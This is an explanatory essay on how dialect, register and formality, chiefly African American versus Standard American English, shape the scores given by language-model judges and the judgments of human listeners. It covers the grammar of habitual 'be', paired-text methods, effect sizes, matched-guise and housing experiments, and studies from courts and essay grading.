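# How dialect, register and formality affect the judgments of language models

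## Dialect, register and formality, and the models that judge text

People now use language models, which are programs that predict text, to mark essays, rate job applications, decide whether posts are abusive, and pick the better of two answers written by other models. Ideally these judgments depend on the content, but they can also depend on the kind of English the writer used. Researchers test for this by putting the same content into two varieties of English and comparing the judgments. Understanding their results requires some idea of how a model arrives at a score and a little linguistics, because "kind of English" covers several different things.

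### One claim written five ways

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a group or region, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Register is the way of speaking or writing that a situation calls for. One person uses several registers, writing differently to a landlord than to a sister, for example. Formality is the aspect of register that ranges from casual to official or academic wording. Surface noise means typos, missing punctuation and similar irregularities that don't follow any dialect's grammar.

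Most of the research compares the dialects Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). SAE is the variety that American schools teach and that appears in edited print. Millions of people in the United States speak AAE, which many sources call AAVE or AAL. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that AAE speakers include people who are not African American, and that some African Americans do not speak it.

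| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Formal standard English | The bus generally arrives late on Mondays, and passengers receive no explanation. |
| Casual standard English | The bus usually shows up late Mondays, and nobody bothers telling us why. |
| AAE | The bus be late on Mondays, and don't nobody tell us why. |
| English with second-language features | The bus is usually late in Mondays, and nobody explain us why. |
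| Standard English with typos | The bus is usualy late on Mondays and noboddy tels us why |

The two standard versions at the top share a dialect and differ in register. The AAE version has different grammar. In it, *be* marks a habit, and the negative verb moves to the front of its clause. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) illustrates this second pattern with "don't nobody know what I had". The second-language version has a wrong preposition and treats *explain* like *tell*, as a learner might. A spellchecker would fix most of the typos and would not change the other four sentences.

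Even in a made-up example, some kinds of English are hard to tell apart. The learner's "nobody explain" lacks an *-s*, but AAE grammar also allows a verb without that *-s* ("when he come down here"), so the missing letter alone does not show which kind of English the text is written in. The meaning also differs slightly between versions, since "bothers" adds a note of grievance that the formal version lacks. Researchers call two such texts a meaning-matched pair, though the match is always approximate.

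### What makes a variety standard

In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill argues that standard English is one dialect among many, which differs from the others in its grammar, and that "standard" means neither "correct" nor "formal". It became the standard because the people with the most power and wealth already spoke it, and dictionaries and grammar books then fixed its forms. Trudgill estimates that about 12 to 15 percent of the British population are native speakers of it, concentrated at the top of the social scale.

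On this account dialect and formality vary independently. "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is standard English in a very informal style. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is a rather formal sentence in a dialect of northern England. Philosophy professors in Bern, Trudgill notes, may discuss Kant in the local Swiss German dialect with all the technical vocabulary in place. (Trudgill's word for formality is "style", and "register" in that essay means only the language of a topic, such as law or medicine. Work on language models tends to use "register" more loosely, for formality too.)

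Stubbs (1986) disagrees, describing Standard English as an intersection of dialect with variation by purpose. Trudgill seems right about the grammar, since nothing in a nonstandard dialect prevents formal speech. But Trudgill also grants that, by social convention, the standard dialect dominates formal situations in most English-speaking societies. A language model learns from what people in those societies wrote, and the formal English in that writing is mostly standard English. Stubbs's description may therefore be more useful for predicting how a model will behave.

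### The rules of habitual *be*

In AAE, "The bus be late" means that the bus is regularly late, because habitual *be* marks something that recurs. People who do not speak AAE often take the sentence for an ungrammatical version of "The bus is late". An AAE speaker complaining about this morning's bus would say "The bus late" or "The bus is late".

Green and Roeper (2007), in *The Acquisition Path for Tense-Aspect*, describe the grammar of habitual *be*. AAE speakers can drop an ordinary *is* but never habitual *be*, which keeps the same form with every subject. Its negative takes *don't*, as in "Netta don't be reading", and its questions take *do*. It also differs in meaning from the plain verb. "Bruce work on old Thunderbirds" could describe a mechanic who knows how to repair those cars but has never had one in the shop. "Bruce be working on old Thunderbirds" is true only if Bruce actually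 works on them from time to time.

In AAE, a sentence with habitual *be* can end in a short question formed with *do*, as in "He be playing baseball, don't he", where *isn't he* would be ungrammatical. According to *Multiple Grammars and the Logic of Learnability in Second Language Acquisition*, people who do not speak AAE sometimes use habitual *be* but fail to form these endings with *do*. This matters for testing because much of the "AAE" in experiments comes from software rules or from language models that rewrite standard sentences.

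The best-known demonstration that children learn the rule is Janice Jackson's 1998 experiment with five- and six-year-olds. She showed them pictures in which Cookie Monster was ill and had no cookies, while Elmo was eating some. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* reports that when Jackson asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster and the other children to Elmo. Green and Roeper report a weaker effect. The AAE-speaking children chose the habitual reading more often than the others, but both groups understood *is* significantly better than habitual *be*. The case for the grammatical distinction doesn't depend on this experiment, which shows a tendency in young children who were still learning the rule.

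A model that reads *be* as a mistake for *is* scores a different claim from the one the writer made, whether or not the model is biased against the dialect. "She be late" means that she is habitually late, while "She is late" means that she is late today.

### Why dialect and informality arrive together

The available data make it hard to change the dialect of a text while holding everything else constant. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, observe that language-technology research on AAE relies mostly on internet text, particularly from Twitter. Much of this text comes from a collection that Blodgett and colleagues built by matching the locations of tweets to US Census data and estimating statistically which words are associated with African American neighborhoods. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American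 Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, describe the collection as 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013.

Tweets are casual, whoever writes them, and they are also noisy. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) describes cutting down repeated letters and deleting emoji and punctuation before analyzing 3,000 tweets from the same collection. A model that marks down an AAE tweet may therefore be reacting to the dialect, the casual register, the noise, or some mixture of these.

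Pairing each tweet with a standard version does not remove the problem. In *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) took 2,019 tweets of at least 15 words that the statistical model had assigned to AAE with at least 99.9 percent confidence. They removed the hashtags and emoji and paid online workers to translate the rest into SAE. The instructions asked for standard grammar and the same intent, but also told workers to expand acronyms or replace them with an equivalent. "Smh" might therefore become "shaking my head", which changes the formality but not the dialect. AAE speakers then checked 156 of the pairs. Native speakers judged that 90 percent kept their intent, and people who switch between the dialects put the figure at 95 percent. This leaves up to a tenth of the pairs in which the two versions differ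 in content. The pairs are still widely used, and *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for software that represents writing style, includes them.

The main alternative is transcribed speech. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) holds transcribed interviews with AAE speakers from several American cities. The transcripts avoid Twitter spelling but are conversational, so they too mix dialect with informality. Distinctive AAE grammar is also sparse in them. De Timmerman and colleagues drew 100 excerpts of five turns each from CORAAL interviews and had a linguist mark five well-known AAE features, including habitual *be*. The linguist found none of the five in 37 of the excerpts. Closely related dialects share most of their forms, and "She is making coffee" is grammatical in both AAE and SAE. A test sentence with three AAE features in a dozen words, like the one about the bus, packs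 them more densely than most real speech does.

Web text also gives a distorted picture of African American English (AAE). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search language model training data for AAE. The results included hip hop lyrics and posts by corporate social media accounts. Native speakers found identifiable AAE features in only 23 percent of the documents that the classifier rated at least 90 percent likely to be AAE. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names.

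*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) notes that real dialect use varies with speaker, region and topic and often comes with social signals that a translation fails to capture. An experiment on translated pairs can thus introduce unwanted differences in formality while omitting context that would be present in deployment.

### How a language model produces a judgment

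A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers can use these probabilities to study how a model judges a writer without asking it for an opinion. For example, they can give it a text followed by an unfinished sentence about the writer, then compare the probabilities of "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word.

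More often the user does ask for a judgment, such as a rating from 1 to 5. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the token "2", 0.3 to "3" and 0.6 to "4". Its most likely answer is 4, and its average answer is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.5. If the probabilities for the same content in another dialect are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, the most likely answer is still 4, but the average falls to 3.3. A study that records only the most likely answer would miss this 0.2-point difference, which can be calculated from the probabilities.

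A model can also write out its reasoning before answering. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 768 tokens to do this. As a check, they repeated their experiments with one-token answers and found the same broad patterns.

Their experiments used side-by-side choices, in which the prompt holds two options and the model must pick one. (Texts can also be judged separately, with each version in its own prompt.) Models struggle to apply a rating scale consistently, and a choice between two options needs no scale. But the order of the options can decide the outcome, so researchers usually ask twice with the order swapped. In the country comparisons that Trhlik and colleagues ran, the same option won in both orders in about 80 percent of trials. The surrounding task also mattered. Asking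 for the choice as part of a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post shifted the models' preferences significantly in 37 percent of the comparisons between tasks. These results concern countries, not dialects, but they are a reason to distrust any single figure for how a model judges.

Researchers call a model that they prompt to score or compare texts an LLM judge. A reward model is a different tool. Its developers train it on many pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and it then outputs a single number, the reward, for any response. In the usual design the difference between two rewards gives the probability that response A beats response B:

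$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's reward is one point higher, that probability is about 73 percent. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 2.5 has no meaning by itself. Other developers then train chatbots to produce responses with higher rewards.

### Paired differences and Cohen's d

Because the scales vary so much, studies need a common way to state the size of an effect. The natural starting point is the paired difference, which is the score for one version of a text minus the score for the other. For example, a model might give a score out of ten to the SAE and AAE versions of each of five essays.

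| Essay | SAE version | AAE version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The essays vary a lot in quality, with the SAE versions scoring from 4 to 8. Subtracting within each pair removes that variation and leaves a mean difference of −1 point. Cohen's d divides a mean difference by a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For paired texts, the divisor is the standard deviation of the differences, here 0.71, so d = −1 / 0.71 = −1.41.

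Some studies instead divide the mean difference by the spread of the scores themselves. In this example that spread is 1.41, so the same ratings give d = −0.71, half the size of the paired d. The usual labels for d, with 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large, apply to this second version. Paired d mostly reflects how consistent the difference is from pair to pair. A model that took almost exactly a tenth of a point off every AAE essay would have a very large paired d, yet might not change a single grade, so studies should always report the raw difference alongside it.

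Groenwold and colleagues scored the last five words of each AAE tweet and of its SAE translation with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label movie reviews as positive or negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AAE versions averaged −0.14 and the SAE versions 0.01, a paired difference of −0.15. Two simpler sentiment tools, averaged, gave a difference of only −0.05 on the same words. All of these tools are old now, but the size of a penalty still depends on the tool used to measure it.

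### Where these judgments count

Researchers and companies use language models to label text in bulk, a job that people used to do by hand. De Timmerman and colleagues asked models to find AAE features in the CORAAL excerpts. They scored the results with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 when it reasoned first and 0.69 when it did not, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. Without reasoning, Gemini mostly erred by reporting features that were not there. These are small models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

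Schools and examiners have long graded students against the standard dialect. Stubbs wrote in 1986 that success in British public examinations depended heavily on mastery of written Standard English, and De Timmerman and colleagues note that American schools routinely assess AAE-speaking children against mainstream norms. A model that marks essays continues this practice, and whether a lower mark for nonstandard dialect counts as bias depends partly on what the mark is for. Employers who screen applications with a model face the same question about cover letters and interview answers, usually without a rubric that applicants can read.

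Moderation systems score posts for toxicity and hide or remove the worst. *How AI Fails* (2025) presents a teaching tool that shows dialect bias in such systems. The tool uses 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets from the same Twitter collection. The tweets' casual register is less of a flaw here, because casual posts are what moderators deal with.

Model judgments also affect how other models are trained. Developers filter training text automatically for language, toxicity and quality. Deas and colleagues found that most of the 16 filters they examined were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE, especially with song lyrics and social media posts. AAE was scarce in every collection they examined, making up 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. Later in training,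 reward models and LLM judges score the new model's answers, and any preference for one kind of English in those scores can affect how the new model writes.

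## The matched-guise experiment and what human listeners infer

Psychologists measure how people judge each other's speech mainly with the matched-guise experiment. Listeners rate recordings that seem to come from different speakers, but one person has made two or more of them in different languages or dialects. Each of that person's recordings is called a guise. Researchers have since borrowed the design to test language models. Why listeners' ratings differ is still disputed, and the same question applies to the models' ratings.

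### Montreal, 1960

Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum introduced the matched-guise method in *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages* (1960). They worked at McGill University in Montreal, where French and English speakers lived side by side and English speakers held most of the better jobs. They recorded four bilingual speakers reading the same short passage, once in French and once in English, and added two other voices as fillers. Listeners heard ten recordings and had no reason to suspect that they were hearing anyone twice.

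About 130 students took part, roughly half of them English-speaking and half French-speaking. After hearing each voice, they rated the speaker on 14 traits: height, good looks, leadership, sense of humor, intelligence, religiousness, self-confidence, dependability, entertainingness, kindness, ambition, sociability, character and likability. Asking about a trait like height is useful because the same man is equally tall in both languages. If listeners think he is taller when he speaks English, the difference comes from their ideas about English speakers.

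The English-speaking students rated the English guises higher on seven of the 14 traits, including height, intelligence and dependability, roughly as the team expected. The French-speaking students favored the English guises on even more traits, ten of the 14. They rated the French guises higher only on kindness and religiousness.

Lambert and colleagues took this to mean that French Canadians had absorbed the majority's low opinion of them. They may be right, but a student who knew that English speakers ran most of Montreal's large firms could also rate an English voice as more ambitious and self-confident without thinking any less of French speakers. Trait ratings reflect both what listeners believe about a group's position and how they feel about the group, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

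Other research supports this result. Roessel and Schoel (2019), in *Shedding new light*, cite studies in which nonnative listeners marked down nonnative accents, including the accent of their own language background. According to Freie Universität Berlin's announcement *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*, Schulte, Basch, Hay and Melchers found that job applicants with nonstandard speech did no better when the interviewer also spoke a nonstandard variety. Having members of a group do the rating therefore may not remove the penalty.

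### What the design controls

Voices differ in pitch, speed, warmth, apparent age and other qualities, and listeners respond to these differences. Having one person record both guises removes most of them. According to Schiffman's lecture notes on the method, the speakers must be able to pass as native in both varieties, and the passages must have the same content.

The method also depends on concealment. If listeners knew they were hearing one person twice, most would rate the person's intelligence the same both times, because it could not have changed between recordings. Concealment also lets researchers avoid asking listeners directly about French Canadians, a question that invites polite answers. *Judging Personality from Language Usage: A Filipino Example*, an early application of the technique in the Philippines, argues that it draws out more personal reactions to a group than a direct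 questionnaire does.

Listeners don't know that a voice repeats, but they do know that they are rating strangers by how they talk. Gardner and Lambert conceded in 1972 that the ratings might reflect what people think they ought to say in public. *Modern notions of accent-ism* (Roessel and Schoel, 2020) questions researchers' frequent reply that people have little reason to hide prejudice against accents because it is socially acceptable. If people do hide it, deliberate ratings understate the prejudice, and may understate it more among listeners who worry about seeming prejudiced.

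Other critics object that the task is artificial. Listeners in a classroom or laboratory must rate the kindness of a stranger they hear reading aloud, when in ordinary life they might form no opinion at all. Lee argued in 1971 that repeating the same passage makes this worse, because once listeners know the content, they have only the language left to notice. The usual remedy is to split listeners into groups that each hear one guise, along with identical filler recordings to check that the groups rate alike. This removes the contrast between guises, but researchers can no longer compare each listener's ratings across guises, so they need many more people to detect an effect of the same size.

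The harder problem is choosing the passage, because no content suits two varieties equally well. A paragraph of philosophy read in SAE sounds like a lecture, while the same paragraph in a working-class dialect may sound like a joke or a performance, and listeners may be reacting to the mismatch. Agheyisi and Fishman pointed out in 1970 that the technique treats each variety as if it had only one style, although real speakers use several. How strange a pairing sounds also depends on the community. Trudgill's philosophy professors in Bern, discussing their subject in dialect, would not sound strange to their neighbors. A result from one passage in one city may therefore not carry over to another passage, even in the same city.

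A matched-guise speaker usually grew up with one of the varieties and performs the other, perhaps with exaggeration. For some pairs of varieties, no available speaker can do both convincingly. Many researchers therefore use the verbal guise, in which different people record the different varieties. Every voice is then authentic, but the voices again differ in ways other than dialect. If one SAE speaker sounds lively and one AAE speaker sounds tired, the experiment will show a dialect effect even among listeners with no opinion about dialects. Recording many speakers of each variety and treating them as a sample solves this problem. Experiments with two or three voices per variety are common, and their results partly reflect those particular speakers.

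### Competence and warmth

Researchers usually sort the traits into status and solidarity traits. Status traits, such as intelligence, education and social class, concern competence and standing. Solidarity traits, such as kindness, friendliness and honesty, concern warmth. The French-speaking students in Montreal roughly followed this division, rating the English guises as more intelligent and self-confident but the French ones as kinder.

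Fuertes, Gottdiener and colleagues (2012) pooled 116 effect sizes from 20 published studies that compared standard accents with foreign or minority accents. They sorted the effects into status, solidarity and dynamism (how lively and active a speaker seems). Speakers with standard accents were rated higher on all three, with a Cohen's d of 0.99 for status, 0.86 for dynamism and 0.52 for solidarity. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average speaker with a standard accent is rated higher on status than about 84 percent of speakers with nonstandard accents, and higher on solidarity than about 70 percent.

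In the pooled results, listeners rate nonstandard speakers lower than standard speakers on both competence and warmth, though the gap is smaller for warmth. Textbook summaries often say that nonstandard speakers rate lower on competence but higher on warmth, which these results don't support as a general rule. Individual studies vary a great deal. In 1967, Strongman and Woosley had students from the north and south of England rate London and Yorkshire accents, and the students' attitudes to the two accents hardly differed.

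Listeners in these experiments also have almost nothing but the voice to judge by, so accent should affect their judgments more than it affects how people judge a colleague or a neighbor. A 2022 Canadian study by Teló and colleagues, described in *Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* (2024), points that way. In it, accent bias depended on how well speakers had shown they could do the job and on the occupation's prestige.

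Hiring falls in between, because interviewers have only a little other information. Hosoda, Nguyen and Stone-Romero (2012), in *The effect of Hispanic accents on employment decisions*, compared applicants with a Mexican Spanish accent to applicants with a standard American one. Participants rated the applicant with the Mexican Spanish accent as less suitable and less likely to reach a managerial position, and fewer of them chose to hire that applicant. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of this kind in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* and report that people see candidates with standard accents as more hireable. They suggest that employers may worry that an accent will get in the way of communication at work, or that they may infer from the accent that the candidate belongs to a group they look down on.

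Wage data also fit the pattern. *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety* (King, 2024) summarizes a 2009 study by the economist Jeffrey Grogger. Black workers whose voices listeners could clearly identify as Black earned 12 percent less than white workers of comparable skill, while Black workers with less identifiable voices earned about the same as white workers. This gap is weaker evidence about dialect than an experiment would provide, because people who sound different may also differ in where they live and whom they know.

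### One caller, three dialects

The best-known experiment outside the laboratory began when the linguist John Baugh was looking for an apartment in the San Francisco area. Baugh, who is African American and grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a dialect of Mexican American communities. After his own experiences trying to rent, he turned the search into a test. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes it.

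Baugh found landlords in five areas through newspaper advertisements. He called each landlord three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart. Every call opened with "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." He gave a different false name and return number for each dialect. The outcome was whether the landlord agreed to show the apartment.

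| Area | White residents | Calls per dialect | SAE | AAE | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 32% | 118 | 58% | 79% | 62% |
| Oakland | 33% | 211 | 69% | 72% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 54% | 310 | 72% | 64% | 53% |
| Palo Alto | 85% | 263 | 63% | 48% | 32% |
| Woodside | 95% | 87 | 70% | 29% | 22% |

In Woodside, these percentages come to 61 appointments for the SAE caller, 25 for the AAE caller and 19 for the Chicano English caller, out of 87 calls each. In East Palo Alto, where Black residents outnumbered white residents, the AAE caller's appointment rate was 22 percentage points higher than the SAE caller's.

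Pooling the five areas would hide most of this variation. Over all 989 calls in each dialect, callers got an appointment 67 percent of the time using SAE and 60 percent using AAE. That seven-point gap averages a large penalty for AAE, a moderate one and some advantages, and it depends on how many apartments were advertised in each area. Purnell and colleagues compare each figure with 50 percent, which they treat as chance, but there is no reason to expect half of rental calls to lead to an appointment. Comparing the dialects within each area is more informative.

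The experiment's great strength is that it measures people's behavior rather than their stated opinions. Most of its weaknesses come from the caller. Baugh knew which dialect he was using and what he expected to happen, and only the opening line was fixed, so his manner later in the conversation could have varied with the guise. He may also have exaggerated the dialects. To check, Purnell and colleagues mixed his recordings with those of other speakers and played them to 421 Stanford students, who chose the speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. The students gave the intended answer for 84 percent of his AAE recordings, 86 percent of the SAE ones and 91 percent of the Chicano English ones, much the same as for the other speakers.

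A further test used only the word "hello" from the recordings. Fifty white students at the University of Delaware, all SAE speakers, identified the dialect correctly 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. One word was enough for only two of the three dialects, though the 72 percent figure is often cited as general proof. The students recognized SAE 88 percent of the time and Chicano English 80 percent, but AAE only 46 percent, and they mistook it for SAE almost as often (42 percent). Purnell and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the Chicano English caller did worst in four of the five areas. Baugh's Chicano English may have been easier to recognize as nonstandard than his AAE, in which case the ranking is weak evidence of how landlords feel toward the two groups.

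Listeners could judge the dialect of "hello" only by its sound. In Baugh's AAE version, for instance, the first syllable lasted longer and the pitch peaked earlier. These cues are absent from writing, so a reader must infer the dialect from grammar, vocabulary and spelling.

### An account of a weekend

Such inferences can have consequences in court. In a California case, *Box v. Superior Court*, a potential juror pronounced "police" with the stress on the first syllable, as many AAE speakers do. According to King and Rickford's *Language on Trial* (2023), the prosecutor cited this pronunciation as evidence of an "unfriendly feeling" toward law enforcement, and the juror was dismissed.

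King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022), in *Dialect on Trial*, tested what listeners infer from an alibi. A 32-year-old African American professor from California recorded the alibi, a two-minute account of a weekend, in both AAE and SAE. In writing, the two versions differ only slightly. In an excerpt that King prints, the SAE version has "around nine o' clock" and "After that I went to the grocery store", and the AAE version has "'round nine o' clock" and "After that, I had went to the grocery store". The team randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to hear one version and told them nothing about the speaker.

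Students who heard the AAE version were more likely to think that the speaker was Black, less educated and involved with a gang. Ratings of social class and trustworthiness did not differ, nor did ratings of credibility, which matters most for an alibi. With about 58 listeners per version, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Most students in both the SAE and AAE groups identified the speaker as Black, as lacking a college degree and as coming from a lower-class or working-class background, although he was a professor. They inferred his race from his voice and drew conclusions from it whichever dialect he used. The experiment therefore measures the effect of AAE for a man whom listeners already perceive as Black, which is probably smaller than the effect for a speaker whose race they could not guess.

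In a follow-up with the same title, Dunbar, King and Vaughn (2024) again had participants hear a Black man describe his weekend, and told half of them that the account was an alibi. This time the AAE version lowered ratings of the speaker's character and raised ratings of his criminal tendencies. Listeners also rated his socioeconomic status lower, which the first study had not found. Judgments of education moved in the same direction in both studies and seem to be the most dependable finding.

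A lower opinion of a speaker doesn't necessarily lead to a different verdict. Kurinec and Weaver (2019) gave mock jurors a written summary of a criminal case with a recording of a witness or a defendant, and varied the speaker's dialect and race separately. The jurors found AAE speakers less professional and less educated. But when the evidence favored the prosecution, they found the defendant who spoke standard English less credible than the one who spoke AAE, and were more likely to convict him. Kurinec and Weaver suggest that people may judge a wrongdoer especially harshly when he seems to belong to their own group. A secondary analysis linked AAE to worse overall evaluations, and worse evaluations to more guilty verdicts, but these links don't show that the dialect changed the verdicts.

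King and Rickford oversimplify this experiment when they summarize it as yielding more guilty verdicts against AAE speakers. The recordings may also have contained too few AAE features to test the idea properly. Kurinec and Weaver counted 0.05 to 0.07 AAE features per word in the defendant's recording, about half the density of the witness's recording, and 56 percent of the jurors who heard it believed he was speaking a standard dialect. When they analyzed only the jurors who had correctly identified the defendant's race and dialect, those jurors were more likely to convict the AAE speaker, but only when the evidence favored the defense.

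### Long words and marked essays

All of these experiments vary the dialect. Far fewer vary formality within a single dialect, and their results are mixed.

Levin, Giles and Garrett (1994), in *The Effects of Lexical Formality and Accent on Trait Attributions*, varied a speaker's accent and word choice separately to distinguish their effects. Listeners rated the speaker's status higher when the wording was formal.

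Daniel Oppenheimer tested that assumption in a 2006 article, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. In the first experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates read personal statements from applicants to a graduate program in English literature and decided whether to admit them. Oppenheimer left some statements unchanged, replaced every noun, verb and adjective in others with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, and did the same to every third eligible word in the rest. On a scale from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to accept), the original statements averaged 0.67, the partly inflated ones −0.17 and the fully inflated ones −2.1.

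A thesaurus can supply synonyms that don't fit, so those readers may have been penalizing misused words. Oppenheimer's next two experiments address this objection. In one, readers judged the author of a passage from Descartes to be more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations. In the other, he took dissertation abstracts full of long words and substituted shorter ones. Readers thought the writer of the simplified version was more intelligent, even though any awkward substitutions were in that version.

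Both sets of results can be right. Levin and colleagues compared formal wording with less formal wording that listeners could follow about equally well. Oppenheimer's long words made the text harder to read, and he argues that readers blamed the author for their own effort. Formality may help a writer until it starts to slow the reader down. Neither study included slang, chatty phrasing or missing punctuation, which researchers most often mean when they call a language model's input informal.

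Dialect and formality both matter in essay marking, because graders expect formal standard English. *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment* (Johnson and VanBrackle, 2012) studied the raters of a writing exam that the state of Georgia required of its college students. The raters had learned to grade holistically, weighing content and development as well as mechanics. They rated essays containing features typical of AAE writers, errors typical of second-language writers, or errors typical of SAE writers. They were harsher on the AAE features than on either kind of error, and were lenient toward the second-language errors.

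An exam in standard written English can be expected to mark down departures from it, but that does not explain why one set of departures should lose more marks than another. A missing verb ending is the same whoever leaves it out. Perhaps graders base their marks on a guess about the writer, forgiving a learner for not yet knowing the rule but seeing an American student who writes AAE as careless.

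### Stereotype or effort

In 2013 Rachel Jeantel, a 19-year-old AAE speaker from Miami, testified for almost six hours as the star prosecution witness in the trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin. King reports that one juror later said they had never heard some of the phrases Jeantel used, felt sorry for her because of her education, and did not find her credible. The juror's reaction could be explained by their ideas about people who talk like Jeantel or by the effort of understanding her.

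The older explanation is that listeners use an accent or dialect to identify the speaker's group, then apply their beliefs about that group. The second is based on the finding that people like and trust things that are easy to process. For example, they are more inclined to believe a statement printed in a legible color. Unfamiliar speech takes more effort to process, and listeners may mistake that effort for a fault in the speaker or the message. Both explanations predict lower ratings for nonstandard speech, so an ordinary matched-guise experiment can't distinguish between them.

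Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to isolate the effect of the effort it takes to understand an accent. Participants heard trivia statements such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", spoken in a native, mild or heavy accent, and marked on a 14-centimeter line how true each one seemed. The experimenter explained that the speakers were only reading out sentences she had written, so that their own knowledge would be irrelevant. Each participant first recorded a few such sentences and learned only afterward which were true.

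Listeners placed statements in a native accent an average of 7.59 centimeters from the "definitely false" end of the line, against 6.95 for a mild accent and 6.84 for a heavy one, a difference of about 5 percent of the line. In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar warned new participants that hard-to-understand speech might affect their judgments. These participants rated statements in a mild accent about the same as native speech (7.52 against 7.47), but still placed those in a heavy accent lower (6.90).

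The experiment is ingenious but small, and it is a verbal guise, with different speakers for each level of accent. Twenty-eight people heard three speakers at each level, and the analysis allowed for chance differences between listeners and between statements but not between speakers, so a couple of unconvincing voices could have produced the result. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue against stereotypes as the explanation partly because participants could not identify the speakers' native languages, but a listener can react to somebody as foreign without being able to tell Turkish from Polish.

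Attempts to repeat the finding have had little success. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, played 65 students trivia statements in native, Brazilian and Korean accents and found no difference in how true they seemed. To test the effort account separately from accent, they also had a native speaker read the statements over white noise or a babble of voices. Other listeners confirmed that louder noise made the speech harder to understand, but the noise had no effect on judgments of truth. These noise experiments had between 12 and 26 participants each, so they could have missed an effect as small as the original one. In their last study, 60 students heard product reviews and guessed the products' prices. Positive reviews raised the guesses a great deal, but the reviewer's accent made no difference, even though listeners found the accented reviews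 harder to follow.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, studied the question using the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more readily if one has heard it before. The standard explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process. If a foreign accent interferes with processing, it should change how much repetition increases belief. But repetition raised belief by a similar amount whether people heard native or foreign-accented speakers.

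In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered replication of an experiment by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, in which practice at listening to a foreign accent had made people trust it more. The replication used Polish-accented English, and neither the accent nor the practice affected how true the statements seemed. FORRT's public catalog of replications lists this as a failed replication of *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*. Barlow and colleagues point out that the accent did not impair comprehension either, and that the effort account predicts no loss of belief when listening takes no extra effort. They are right about the logic, but it also means that their experiment is little help in deciding whether the account is true.

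Effort may still affect listeners' opinions of the speaker, as distinct from their belief in a statement. Dragojevic and Giles (2016), in *I Don't Like You Because You're Hard to Understand*, added background noise to recorded speech, much as Souza and Markman had, but asked listeners to evaluate the speaker. The noise made the speech harder to process and lowered the evaluations. A stereotype cannot easily explain this result, because noise carries no information about the speaker's ethnicity or class.

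The reverse experiment keeps the sound the same and changes the speaker's apparent group. King and Rickford describe work by Donald Rubin in which listeners heard one voice while looking at a picture of either a white or an Asian face. The face affected how well they thought they understood the voice. In this case, an expectation about the group led to the difficulty. This makes the two accounts hard to separate, since a listener who reports that an accent is hard to follow may be reporting a stereotype.

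Some of the difficulty is real, though. King and Rickford report that when Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested certified court reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of everyday AAE, the reporters transcribed only 59.5 percent of the utterances correctly and accurately paraphrased only 33 percent. To be certified, they had needed at least 95 percent accuracy on standard English. In a police transcript from East Palo Alto, "I'm fitna be admitted" (I'm about to be admitted) became "I'm fit to be admitted", a mistake that good will toward the speaker would not correct.

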